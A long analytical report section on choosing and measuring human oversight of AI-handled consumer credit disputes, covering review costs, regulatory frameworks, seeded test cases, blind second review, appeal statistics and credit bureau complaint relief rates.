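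Vendors' claims need the same care. ServiceNow's statement that AI could automate the whole dispute process and Quavo's promised staff savings are not verified results from a lender whose AI closes disputes alone. A lender that says AI "resolves" most of its disputes may be counting cases that an employee approved or that consumers abandoned. To judge such a claim, an outsider would need to know how many disputes closed with no employee involved, how many of those were rejected, and how many of the rejections proved wrong when someone re-examined the evidence.

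### The case for closing disputes automatically

Speed matters most to consumers who are short of money. If software refunds a duplicate charge in seconds, a consumer may be able to make a rent payment she would have missed while waiting for an employee to review her dispute. A slow, careful process could harm her more than a fast one that occasionally pays an invalid claim.

Automation can also make outcomes more consistent. The credit officers that Baer and Schnall studied differed widely in how readily they approved requests, and a fixed rule would remove the luck of which officer handles a request. A language model might not, because it can give different answers to the same question. A lender should therefore test the model's consistency.

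The argument for outcomes with no human decision is strongest when the outcome favors the consumer. Billing claims can be resolved in the consumer's favor without an investigation. Under Equifax's internal process, a consumer whose documents met the company's rules could have her file corrected without waiting for the furnisher. These rules would have been much less harmful if documents that failed them had gone to an employee with the authority to act on them.

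Lenders also have more reason to notice mistaken credits than mistaken rejections. If a fault refunds too many claims, the lender loses money and someone will eventually investigate, but a fault that rejects valid claims saves money and may make the accounts look better than usual. Automatic rejection therefore needs a check from outside the process.

Even an outcome in the consumer's favor can go wrong. Deleting a whole account because of one wrong late payment also removes the record of years of on-time payments. A bureau that deletes an entry just to meet its deadline may later restore it, as Experian allegedly did.

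### Review on request

Many companies that automate decisions offer a human review to anyone who asks, and the EU and UK rules described earlier require this for many significant decisions. Reviewing cases on request costs much less than reviewing every case, but it corrects mistakes only if the people affected ask and the reviewers reach the right answer.

In the earlier example of 10,000 disputes, the AI proposed 4,000 rejections, 300 of them wrong. Suppose all 4,000 take effect, 5 percent of the wrongly rejected consumers ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the mistakes they see. Fifteen people would ask, 12 of them would get the right answer, and 288 wrong rejections would stand. Reviewers who checked every proposed rejection and caught half of the mistakes would have corrected 150. Review on request would match that only if 62.5 percent of the wrongly rejected consumers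 asked for it. If hurried reviewers checked every rejection but caught only a fifth of the mistakes, 25 percent would be enough.

It is hard to say how many consumers would ask for a human review. Lawsuits give a rough idea of how few people pursue a grievance to the end. Consumers and others filed 7,750 federal cases under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Lex Machina 2026 Consumer Protection Litigation Report* (2026). Equifax and Experian together handle more than 21 million disputes a year, at the monthly rates the CFPB gives, so there was fewer than one lawsuit for every 2,700 disputes. This isn't an appeal rate, because suing is far harder than asking for a review, many consumers had already won their disputes, and some suits concerned other matters. But a lender that expects complaints to reveal most of its mistakes should have evidence that they do.

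The people who ask for a review may also not be those who need it most. Someone who works two jobs, reads English poorly or assumes that the bank must be right is less likely to object than someone with a lawyer. Customers are also unlikely to request a review of a credit they should not have received, so this safeguard does little about false acceptances unless the merchant objects.

Bank of America shows how a formal way to reach a person can fail in practice. Californians with frozen accounts spent hours a day on the phone with the bank and got wrong information about who had frozen their money. Until March 2021, the bank generally told them to verify their identity through the state's unemployment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1 percent of its calls. The bank made an exception only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a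 politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

A lender can make human review easier to get. Its notice should give the specific reason for the rejection, list the documents the AI used and let the consumer request human review in one step. A consumer who can see that the AI did not use her bank statement has a concrete reason to object.

Review requests can also reveal a repeated fault, and finding it matters more than correcting outcomes one at a time. If the misread date format causes 1,000 wrong rejections and 2 percent of those consumers ask for a review, the lender will receive about 20 requests. Reviewers who handle each request separately will correct at most 20 outcomes. If they notice that all 20 involve the same bank, the lender can also reopen the other 980 without waiting for those consumers to ask.

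This works badly for small groups. If the fault affects only 40 people and each has a 2 percent chance of asking, there is a 45 percent chance none will. Outsiders who look for patterns across companies will also have less information, because the CFPB plans to stop publishing the text of consumers' complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. A lender that lets AI reject claims alone therefore has to draw its own random sample of rejections, including those nobody has contested, and have a person decide them again from the original evidence.

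## Choosing a mode for each kind of dispute

A lender can choose between the modes by comparing the cost of wrong outcomes with the cost of human review. The error rates and costs in this section are invented. The published schemes for matching oversight to risk are general guidance and proposals about AI, not findings about credit disputes.

### When a review pays for itself

Let C be the cost of a wrong outcome and r the cost of one review. If AI decides alone, wrong outcomes cost an average of pC per dispute. If a person reviews every proposal, the lender pays r each time, and wrong outcomes still cost C multiplied by the final error rate from the earlier formula. Review is therefore worthwhile when

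C[pd − (1 − p)f] > r

The expression in brackets is the share of disputes that review corrects minus the share where it makes a correct outcome wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong in 4 percent of disputes, reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of its correct proposals, and a review costs $8. If reviewers catch half of the AI's mistakes, the expression equals 1.04 percent, and a review is worth its cost when a wrong outcome costs more than about $770. If they catch 80 percent, the threshold falls to about $360.

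If reviewers catch only 20 percent, the expression is negative, so review makes things worse however much is at stake. A lender with weak reviewers therefore can't solve the problem by giving them only the most important cases.

The average successful card dispute is worth $197 to the cardholder, well below both thresholds. A typical card dispute would not justify a review based on the refund alone, but the refund is often a poor measure of C.

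### Which costs the lender counts

The lender chooses the value of C, but the consumer bears much of the loss. Wrongly rejecting a $60 claim may cost the lender no more than a second phone call. If the lender counted only costs like this, it would find almost no rejections worth reviewing.

Lenders also need separate error rates and error costs for proposed rejections and proposed acceptances, because averages would hide the difference in the value of reviewing them. In the earlier example of 10,000 disputes, the AI was wrong in 7.5 percent of its proposed rejections and 1.7 percent of its proposed acceptances. Suppose a false rejection costs $400, a false acceptance costs $200, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. Reviewing a proposed rejection then prevents $15.00 of harm on average and causes $1.85 through mistaken overrides. The net gain of $13.15 exceeds the $8 cost of the review.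 Reviewing a proposed acceptance prevents $1.67 of harm and causes $3.93, so it would do more harm than good even if it were free.

A mistake that the lender can reverse next month costs less than one that loses someone a mortgage. Suppose a wrongly confirmed late payment costs each consumer $100, plus another $10,000 for the one in 20 who is about to buy a home. A lender that compared the average cost of $600 with the $770 threshold would review none of these disputes, although reviewing a home buyer's case would be worth about $105. Asking about pending loan applications at intake, as suggested earlier, would help the lender identify home buyers.

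The comparison also treats d as fixed, but d may fall as reviewers get more cases. Suppose reviewers check 300 disputes a day in which a wrong outcome costs $2,000, and they catch 60 percent of the AI's mistakes. The lender then gives the same people another 200 disputes in which a wrong outcome costs $900, and their detection rate falls to 50 percent. The $900 is above the $770 threshold, and reviewing all 200 new disputes prevents about $1,870 of harm a day. But the reviewers also miss 1.2 more mistakes a day among the original 300, at a cost of $2,400. The lender would do better to leave the new disputes to AI, even if the extra reviews were free.

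The evidence on fatigue doesn't show how quickly error detection falls in dispute work. Detection might even rise if a lender removed the easy cases, since people notice mistakes more often when mistakes are common. Lenders should therefore change the mix of cases gradually.

### Published schemes for matching oversight to risk

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, published its final guidance on AI in October 2026. It called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The level of oversight should also depend on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το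 FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Firms set the triggers themselves, so the guidance does not specify which disputes need human approval.

The FSB also withdrew its advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It warned that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts (PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). A lender should therefore reconsider its choice of mode after each such change, as well as when the disputes change.

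The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists factors that affect how harmful a mistake would be, such as whether anyone can reverse it, and factors that affect how likely one is, such as the complexity of the task. It includes a case study of Dayos, a software company that scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

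| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password reset | AI, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | AI proposes and an engineer approves |
| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security change | People only |

This is the closest published model for a lender, but credit disputes differ in two ways. In the lowest tier, the employee who made the request confirms that the AI has solved the problem. An employee can tell whether her password works, for example, but a consumer can't be the final judge of her own claim. Dayos also assigns a tier to each type of request, whereas within one type of dispute, rejecting a claim may cause harm even if accepting it would not.

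IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and counts payments as irreversible. A lender that applied this literally would have staff approve every $18 refund. Confirming a false late-payment entry would seem safer, because it leaves the record unchanged. The framework also suggests blocking an agent's action by default if no supervisor is available. This is sensible when an agent is about to delete a database, but in a dispute it may leave a consumer with a debt she doesn't owe.

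The UK's FCA also focuses on what agents do. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A lender that draws on any of these schemes should count a rejection as an action that needs authorization.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, worked with companies on a way to enforce such rules while an agent is running. Their July 2026 framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Software compares the proposed action with the institution's rules, then denies, escalates, carries out or observes it, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains. A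 lender could use such a checkpoint to hold every proposed rejection until an employee approves it, regardless of the AI's instructions. The framework is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes a grid that rates risk by combining the AI's influence on a decision with the consequences of a mistake. At the highest risk, a person makes the decision and AI only advises. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves the AI's output. At low to medium risk, AI acts while people monitor it. If AI settles a small duplicate charge alone, its influence is high and the consequences are low, which the grid rates as medium risk. Medium risk fits both human approval and monitoring, so the grid doesn't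 determine which to use for even the simplest disputes. The proposal is also untested and inconsistent about credit approval, which it places under human approval in one passage and under full human control in another.

Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability mattered more than keeping a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 105 UK financial firms that completed a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out.

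### Four disputes

The table shows the estimated value of reviewing one proposed rejection in each of four disputes. In the late-payment dispute, "rejection" means confirming the entry. Reviewers catch half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly change 1 percent of its correct proposals. Reviewing an identity-theft claim costs more because someone has to speak to the consumer and examine the account application.

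| Dispute | Proposed rejections that are wrong | Cost of a false rejection | Cost of a false acceptance | Value of one review | Cost of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge of $18 | 50% | $18 | $18 | $4.41 | $8 |
| Canceled subscription, $60 | 10% | $360 | $60 | $17.46 | $8 |
| Late payment on a credit report | 7.5% | $600 | $100 | $21.58 | $8 |
| Identity theft, $3,000 | 30% | $5,000 | $3,000 | $729 | $100 |

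For the small duplicate charge, the lender should use bounded autonomy and let AI accept claims but not reject them. If AI is wrong in 0.3 percent of its proposed acceptances, even a perfect reviewer would save only about 5 cents per case.

The claims that AI would reject, such as two $18 charges four hours apart, are less clear. If half of these claims are valid, rejecting them all costs consumers an average of $9 per claim, and crediting them all costs the lender the same amount. Reviewing them costs more than either. The lender should therefore credit them, as Regulation Z allows, so that no consumer loses money on a valid claim. The sample rule described earlier sends such cases to an employee, which is probably more review than an $18 claim justifies. But the cap on automatic credits should stay, to limit abuse.

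Under the same assumptions, review is worthwhile for unclear duplicate charges above about $33. The recommendation would also change if the consumer reported a lost card, as in the earlier example.

For the canceled subscription, AI can accept the claim without human review if the consumer's cancellation email is dated before the charge, but any rejection should need a person's approval. This combines bounded autonomy with per-case approval. The $360 in the table assumes that a consumer whose claim is wrongly rejected keeps paying the $60 monthly fee for six months. If the lender counted only the disputed $60, a review would be worth $2.46, which is less than it costs.

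An audit could also change this recommendation. If fewer than about 5 percent of the proposed rejections were wrong, the reviews would cost more than they saved. If forged cancellation emails became common, staff would need to check more of the acceptances.

AI can correct the late-payment entry alone when the lender's payment history shows that the consumer paid on time. A person should approve any reply that confirms the entry, after comparing the consumer's bank statement with the lender's records. If these don't settle the question, the reviewer should be able to answer that the lender cannot verify the entry.

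The late-payment review passes the cost test here, although the same $600 average failed it earlier, because AI is wrong more often when it proposes to confirm an entry than it is overall. If fewer than about 3 percent of proposed confirmations were wrong, review would cost more than it saves on average, and the lender could limit it to consumers with a pending loan application. The cost of deleting an accurate late-payment entry is hard to estimate because it falls on future lenders, but the recommendation would hold even if that cost were $1,500 instead of $100.

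An identity-theft claim needs a strict form of per-case approval, in which an employee decides the claim before seeing the AI's proposal. AI can gather the account application, the payment history and the consumer's earlier addresses. It can also immediately block a stolen card and order a new one, since the lender can easily undo these steps. Freezing the whole account is much riskier, as Bank of America's cardholders found.

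The lender could relax this arrangement first for claims that AI proposes to accept. If AI is wrong in 10 percent of those, reviewing one is worth about $105, barely more than it costs. On cost alone, the lender could also stop reviewing proposed rejections if AI got fewer than about 5 percent of them wrong. It would then have to decide whether software should refuse these claims at all.

### Whether some decisions require a person regardless of cost

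Refusing an identity-theft claim often means telling a consumer that the lender doesn't believe her. On one view, she is entitled to have a person make that judgment, even if software would be more accurate. A person can listen to an explanation that the rules' writers didn't foresee, and can take responsibility for disbelieving her. Züger and colleagues discuss dignity as one purpose of human review. EU and UK law gives people a right to human intervention in many significant decisions without having to show first that the software was wrong.

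A cost comparison cannot express the claim that a consumer is owed a decision by a person. If C measures only the harm from wrong outcomes, it counts no harm to a consumer whom AI correctly refuses. The lender could also count being refused by a machine as a harm, but the claim is meant to hold even if that harm is small.

One objection to human review is that time spent on one consumer's dispute is taken from others. If a lender promised everyone a human reviewer, each reviewer might have only seconds per case, and nobody would get a real hearing. Some consumers would also rather have a fast, accurate answer from software than wait for a person.

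Another objection is that human review can make a bad system look acceptable. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies legitimize faulty algorithms. He proposed relying on institutional oversight instead. The paper also cites a warning from medicine about a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for the AI's failures. An employee who approves 300 refusals a day could be blamed in the same way.

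These objections are persuasive when the reviewer only clicks "approve", but less so when the reviewer has the time to read the file and the authority to change the outcome. The lender probably can't provide reviewers with that time and authority for every dispute, but it can for a small group of decisions.

The case for a human decision is strongest when a lender refuses a consumer something important and the refusal depends on whether the lender believes her. It is much weaker when software grants what she asked for. A right to human review on request may be enough for smaller refusals, but a person should make any decision to refuse an identity-theft claim.

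Extending this to small refusals need not be expensive. If the lender counted only the disputed $60 in the subscription case, it would pay $8 for a human review worth $2.46, a net cost of $5.54. The lender can reasonably first set aside the decisions that require a person, then use the cost comparison for the rest.

### What lenders lost by removing people

Alex Johnson argues in the newsletter Fintech Takes that consumer lenders removed people wherever they could without asking in each case whether they should. He writes that a human in the loop makes sense in commercial lending, where people still do much of the work. Most consumer loans are too small to justify the cost of an employee's time, so lenders automated those decisions decades ago.

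He argues that lenders also cut payroll costs by making customers upload documents, paying outside companies to verify facts, or leaving some of the work undone. He says the credit bureaus left consumers with almost no ability to supervise or correct their own data. Consumers now have to dispute bad data and recover from identity theft, which he compares to a part-time job, and this burden doesn't appear in lenders' accounts.

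Spinwheel, which sells consumer credit data and payment services, sponsored the essay. Johnson names it among the companies likely to benefit from the changes he predicts. He gives no figures for the harm to consumers, and his claim that AI agents can now do any such work reliably goes well beyond his evidence. But Equifax's use of cheap contractors who could not forward consumers' documents supports his main complaint.

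His argument also shows a weakness in the cost comparison. A lender that starts from its present process considers only whether adding a reviewer is worth $8. It should also consider what staff did before it removed them, including work that never appeared as a decision, such as telling a consumer which document would prove her claim. If nobody does that work now, p may be higher than it needs to be, and a reviewer at the end of the process can't fully make up for the missing work.

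Johnson proposes using AI to bring people back for exceptions, difficult judgments and customers who want someone to take responsibility for a mistake. The cost comparison supports part of this proposal. If AI gathered the evidence and halved the cost of a review to $4, the first threshold in this section would fall from about $770 to $385, provided reviewers still caught half of the mistakes. The lender could then afford to have people review more disputes, or it could keep the savings and employ fewer reviewers, which would continue the pattern Johnson describes.

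## Measuring whether the oversight works

The choice between modes of oversight depends on error rates that each lender has to measure for itself. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure any of those error rates. The best evidence on testing reviewers comes from airport security, and the main public figures on outcomes concern complaints about credit bureaus. The calculations for lenders again use invented numbers.

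### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 AI proposals and override 200 of them, or 2 percent.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI proposals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers correct | 180 | 150 |
| Correct proposals that reviewers spoil | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Final wrong outcomes | 40 | 900 |

A team may override few of its AI's proposals because the AI is rarely wrong or because reviewers rarely check the proposals. A manager who saw only the override rates would think a team of the first kind and a team of the second were equally good.

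The override rate is more useful if the lender also knows the AI error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the two. Even if all of Team B's overrides were right, its reviewers would have corrected only 200 of 1,000 mistakes, so their detection rate is at most 20 percent. In general, the detection rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the AI error rate. A low override rate can therefore show that reviewers miss many mistakes, but it can't confirm that they catch most of them. Team A's limit is 100 percent, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

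### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test dispute with a known error. To make one, the lender might take an old gym dispute in which the cancellation email clearly predates the charge, attach a proposal to reject the claim, and put it in the queue under a new name and date. Software stops the outcome before it reaches anyone. The share of seeded errors that reviewers correct estimates the detection rate. The lender should also seed some correct proposals, because reviewers who expect tests may start overriding anything that looks doubtful.

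Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors. If x is the share they catch and n the number of cases, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the 95 percent confidence range for the true rate:

(x + 1.92/n ± 1.96√(x(1 − x)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 78 percent. That is precise enough to show that review helps. If the AI is wrong in 4 percent of 10,000 disputes and reviewers wrongly overturn 1 percent of its correct proposals, between 184 and 256 wrong outcomes remain, compared with 400 without review. But to reliably detect an improvement from 70 to 75 percent after a change to the review screen, the lender would need about 1,250 seeded errors before the change and as many after it. Estimates for individual reviewers are even less precise, because a reviewer who catches seven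 of ten seeded errors could have a true rate anywhere from 40 to 89 percent.

Seeding also takes up reviewers' time. If 3 percent of cases are seeded errors, a reviewer who handles 30 cases a day sees about one a day and needs roughly five months to see 100. A team of 17 sees 100 in about seven working days, but this adds 15 cases a day to its work. The lender in the earlier queue example could handle only ten more, so it would have to hire another reviewer.

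The results will be misleading if the planted errors differ from the AI's real ones. Staff will tend to plant mistakes they can easily imagine, such as contradictory dates. Reusing mistakes the AI has actually made is better, although these include only the ones somebody found. The lender should also report detection rates for contradictions and missing evidence separately, since reviewers may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other.

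### What airports have learned from planted threats

To test security screeners, many airports project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and immediately learn whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

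A screener had to take about 100 tests to get a score with a reliability of 0.7. At that level, 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences, and the rest is chance. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, and reaching that level took an average of 214 tests. The number of tests required rose over the four years as scores improved, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish between people. Some of the improvement may have come from screeners recognizing old images. A lender would have the same problem if it reused its seeded cases for too long.

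Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images were also more likely to find the real items. But the screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected images. Seeded tests therefore seem useful for comparing people or periods but overstate how many real threats people catch. A lender whose reviewers catch 70 percent of seeded errors should assume they catch a smaller share of real ones.

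Some of the projected images looked artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third showed a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The same team later tested 83 screeners in a simulation and found that threats at odd angles to the rest of the bag were easier to spot. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) estimates that removing this flaw would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

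Seeded cases can therefore work without being perfectly realistic, at least for images. Credit disputes require reading and judgment, so the result may not apply to them. The airport data are also not useful for measuring false overrides, because the system did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

### A second decision without the first

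In a blind second review, a second reviewer decides a random sample of closed disputes again without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's answer. Unlike seeding, this can measure the AI error rate and the final error rate on real cases. The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer approved the AI's proposal as well as cases where they overrode it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements to look for rubber-stamping.

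Blind review measures the detection rate less precisely. If the AI is wrong in 4 percent of cases, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 40 wrong proposals. If reviewers caught 20 of them, the true detection rate could be from about 35 to 65 percent. A lender therefore has good reason to use both methods.

When the two reviewers disagree, either one may be wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outcomes are wrong and the second reviewers are right 95 percent of the time. They will disagree with about 77 outcomes, but about 49 of those disagreements will be their own mistakes. If the lender counted all 77 as errors, it would report more than twice the true number, so a third person should settle each disagreement. A second review will still miss mistakes that both reviewers make and mistakes caused by a document that never reached the file. To find missing documents, the lender would have to contact some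 of the consumers and ask what else they had.

In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, suggests auditing both positive and negative outcomes and gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate. But a fixed percentage is a poor guide, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked. At 10 percent, a lender with 500 disputes a month would check only 50. If it found no errors, its true error rate could still be nearly 6 percent, by the audit bound given earlier. A lender with 100,000 disputes would check 10,000, which is more than it needs for most purposes.

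### Review time and difficulty

Average review time doesn't show whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases. One reviewer might spend three minutes on simple disputes and fifteen on difficult ones, while another spends nine minutes on everything. If half the cases are difficult, both average nine minutes, but the second reviewer may not be adjusting to the evidence at all. The lender can check by plotting review time against the number of pages or conflicting documents in each file. It shouldn't use the AI's confidence to measure difficulty, because cases in which the AI is confidently wrong would then count as easy.

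More activity doesn't necessarily mean better checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though the share of defects they caught varied a lot. A dispute reviewer might spend ten minutes on the merchant's terms and never check the address on the delivery record. Reviewers who know the lender is timing them may leave files open for longer. A lender can use review time to help decide which cases to examine, but not as a substitute for examining them.

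### Appeals and repeat disputes

When a consumer appeals to a senior employee or an ombudsman, someone outside the original decision reviews the case. Recording which decisions are reversed costs the lender little, and the reasons for the reversals can point to a recurring fault. But the reversal rate is easy to misread. If a lender rejects 4,000 disputes, 80 consumers appeal and 40 win, the lender has lost 50 percent of appeals and had 1 percent of its rejections reversed, but neither figure is its error rate.

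Suppose the lender then adds a long appeal form. Only 40 consumers complete it, and 30 of them win. The share of appeals that succeed rises to 75 percent and the share of rejections reversed falls to 0.75 percent, even though the original decisions are no better or worse than before. A reversal may also depend on a document the first reviewer did not have, so the lender should record whether the original file already supported the consumer.

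Repeat disputes can reveal mistakes that never reach an appeal. The lender links claims about the same charge or entry and checks how the later ones ended. If many consumers win on the second attempt without new evidence, the first investigations were probably poor. But credit repair firms may repeat weak claims, and many people with strong claims give up. A company can also lower its repeat rate by refusing to accept repeat disputes.

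Before Rebecca Sheppard sued, TransUnion rejected her fourth attempt to correct her credit report because it did not believe the request came from her. If a company filed such a case as an unverified request instead of a fourth dispute, its figures would omit one of the clearest warnings it could get. ProPublica reported that TransUnion settled soon after her story appeared. Equifax and Experian denied her allegations in court. A settlement is a good reason to reopen the file, though it doesn't establish that the original decision was wrong.

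### Differences between groups of consumers

The average error rate can be low even when the rate for a particular group is high. The lender might compare consumers who write in different languages, or those who send letters with those who use the app. It should compare how often each group's disputes are wrongly rejected, since the group with the higher overall rejection rate may not be the one with the higher rate of wrong rejections.

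Suppose two groups each file 1,000 disputes. The lender rejects 300 from the first group, 15 of them wrongly, and 200 from the second, 40 of them wrongly. The second group has fewer rejections but more than twice as many wrong ones. If every accepted dispute was valid, the lender rejected 2.1 percent of the first group's valid disputes and 4.8 percent of the second's.

This comparison relies on blind review to identify disputes that were wrongly rejected. Small groups need extra sampling. The lender should measure final outcomes as well as the AI's proposals, because reviewers may not correct a bias and can add to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which showing people a model's score did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities.

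### Why silence proves little

A lender that treats closed cases as correct when nobody contests them can miss most wrong rejections. In the earlier example, 300 of the AI's 4,000 proposed rejections, or 7.5 percent, were wrong. Suppose all 4,000 take effect, and 5 percent of the wrongly rejected consumers contest the outcome, along with 1 percent of the others. Of the 3,948 uncontested rejections, 285 are wrong. That is 7.2 percent, only slightly below the original 7.5 percent.

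If the lender treated the decisions in those uncontested cases as the correct answers when testing a new AI system, it would mark the system right for repeating any of the 285 mistakes. Accepted claims are no more reliable for this purpose, because few consumers complain about money they should not have received.

Fully automated outcomes need sampling for the same reason, and they produce fewer warning signs because there are no reviewers to test with seeded cases and no overrides to count. Under bounded autonomy, reviewers receive only the disputes that AI passes to them, so they can't correct mistakes in the others, and their figures don't cover those disputes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, observes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

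The lender should draw its sample from all disputes that consumers started, including any that software closed or lost at intake. For example, a sample of completed investigations would have missed the disputes that Apple never sent to Goldman Sachs.

### Falling relief at the credit bureaus

In March 2026, ProPublica published an analysis of how the three large bureaus responded to complaints filed through the CFPB. It measured relief, meaning that the company paid the consumer or helped her in another way, such as by changing her report. Companies generally close other complaints with an explanation.

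Experian's relief rate fell from nearly 20 percent in 2024 to less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had been fairly steady for several years until the summer of 2025, then roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar decline. ProPublica noted that the falls coincided with the dismantling of the CFPB, whose new acting director had ordered it to stop nearly all work in February 2025.

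The bureaus said many complaints were illegitimate, including a large number from credit repair companies. Under TransUnion's new process, third-party complaints that lack enough documentation go instead to "a more appropriate" internal channel. Experian said it investigates "all legitimate" complaints but did not answer specific questions about its decline.

A surge in invalid complaints can lower a company's relief rate even if it treats valid ones as before. American Banker reported that complaints to the CFPB more than doubled in 2025. If a bureau's complaints doubled and it gave relief in the same number of cases, its rate would halve. That could explain much of TransUnion's decline, though not why Equifax's rate did not fall. Experian's complaints would have had to increase more than twentyfold to lower its rate from 20 percent to below 1 percent in this way. A change in how Experian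 handled complaints is a much more likely explanation. In July 2025, the company argued that it should not have to respond to individual complaints made through the CFPB.

A regulator can use these data to spot an abrupt change at one company and ask about it. The data don't show whether a person or software decided a complaint, or whether the decision was right. A relief rate, like an override rate, doesn't distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones, so Equifax's higher rate may include deletions of accurate information. The data also don't show what happened to the complaints that TransUnion redirected, because the bureaus don't publish results from their internal systems.

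Outsiders can check even less now that the CFPB has stopped publishing the text of complaints. *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the agency called the complaints "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". This is a fair objection to using them to estimate error rates, but readers could still have noticed when many people described the same fault.

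### What a case record needs

A log entry that reads "Rejected, approved by user 417 at 14:02" identifies who clicked but not who decided. For an outsider to reconstruct the decision, the record needs to contain:

- the consumer's claim in her own words, every attachment, and the dates they arrived;
- the AI's classification of the claim, the evidence it used, and any evidence it looked for but could not find;
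- the version of the model, its instructions, and the lender's rules at the time;
- the AI's original proposal, reasons and confidence, in a form that nobody can overwrite;
- the rule that sent the case to a person or let AI decide it alone;
- the reviewer's identity and authority, the documents the reviewer opened, and any judgment recorded before seeing the proposal;
- the final decision, its reasons, and every change to the proposal;
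- the credit, correction or notice that followed, with its date; and
- any later dispute, appeal or reversal.

The AI's written reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the system reached its proposal. The links to particular documents are more useful because an outsider can open those documents and check.

A lender that rents its model from another company may not know when the model changes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) warns of such information gaps between suppliers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them. The lender's contract should therefore require the supplier to report any change to the model.

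A simple test is to give 20 records to someone who had no part in the cases and ask who decided each case and on what evidence. If that person has to ask the dispute team, the records are incomplete.

### What supervisors ask to see

Data protection authorities have published fairly specific lists of what companies should record and test. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects companies to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why, and to record what reviewers considered in each decision. The ICO's *Human review* also calls for a documented test plan that gives the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable error. It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping", in which the company gives misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, presumably to see whether the reviewer sticks to the evidence.

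The EDPS's checklist comes closer to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes. It suggests tracking the error detection rate and how often reviewers override the AI, and regularly planting anomalies. But the checklist is voluntary, covers EU institutions instead of lenders, and is not a formal test of compliance. The AI Act will require ongoing record-keeping for high-risk systems, though most dispute handling probably falls outside that category.

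Regulators are still working out what counts as effective oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining a clear standard for it is an unsolved problem. In an assessment of its draft guidance on automated decisions, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

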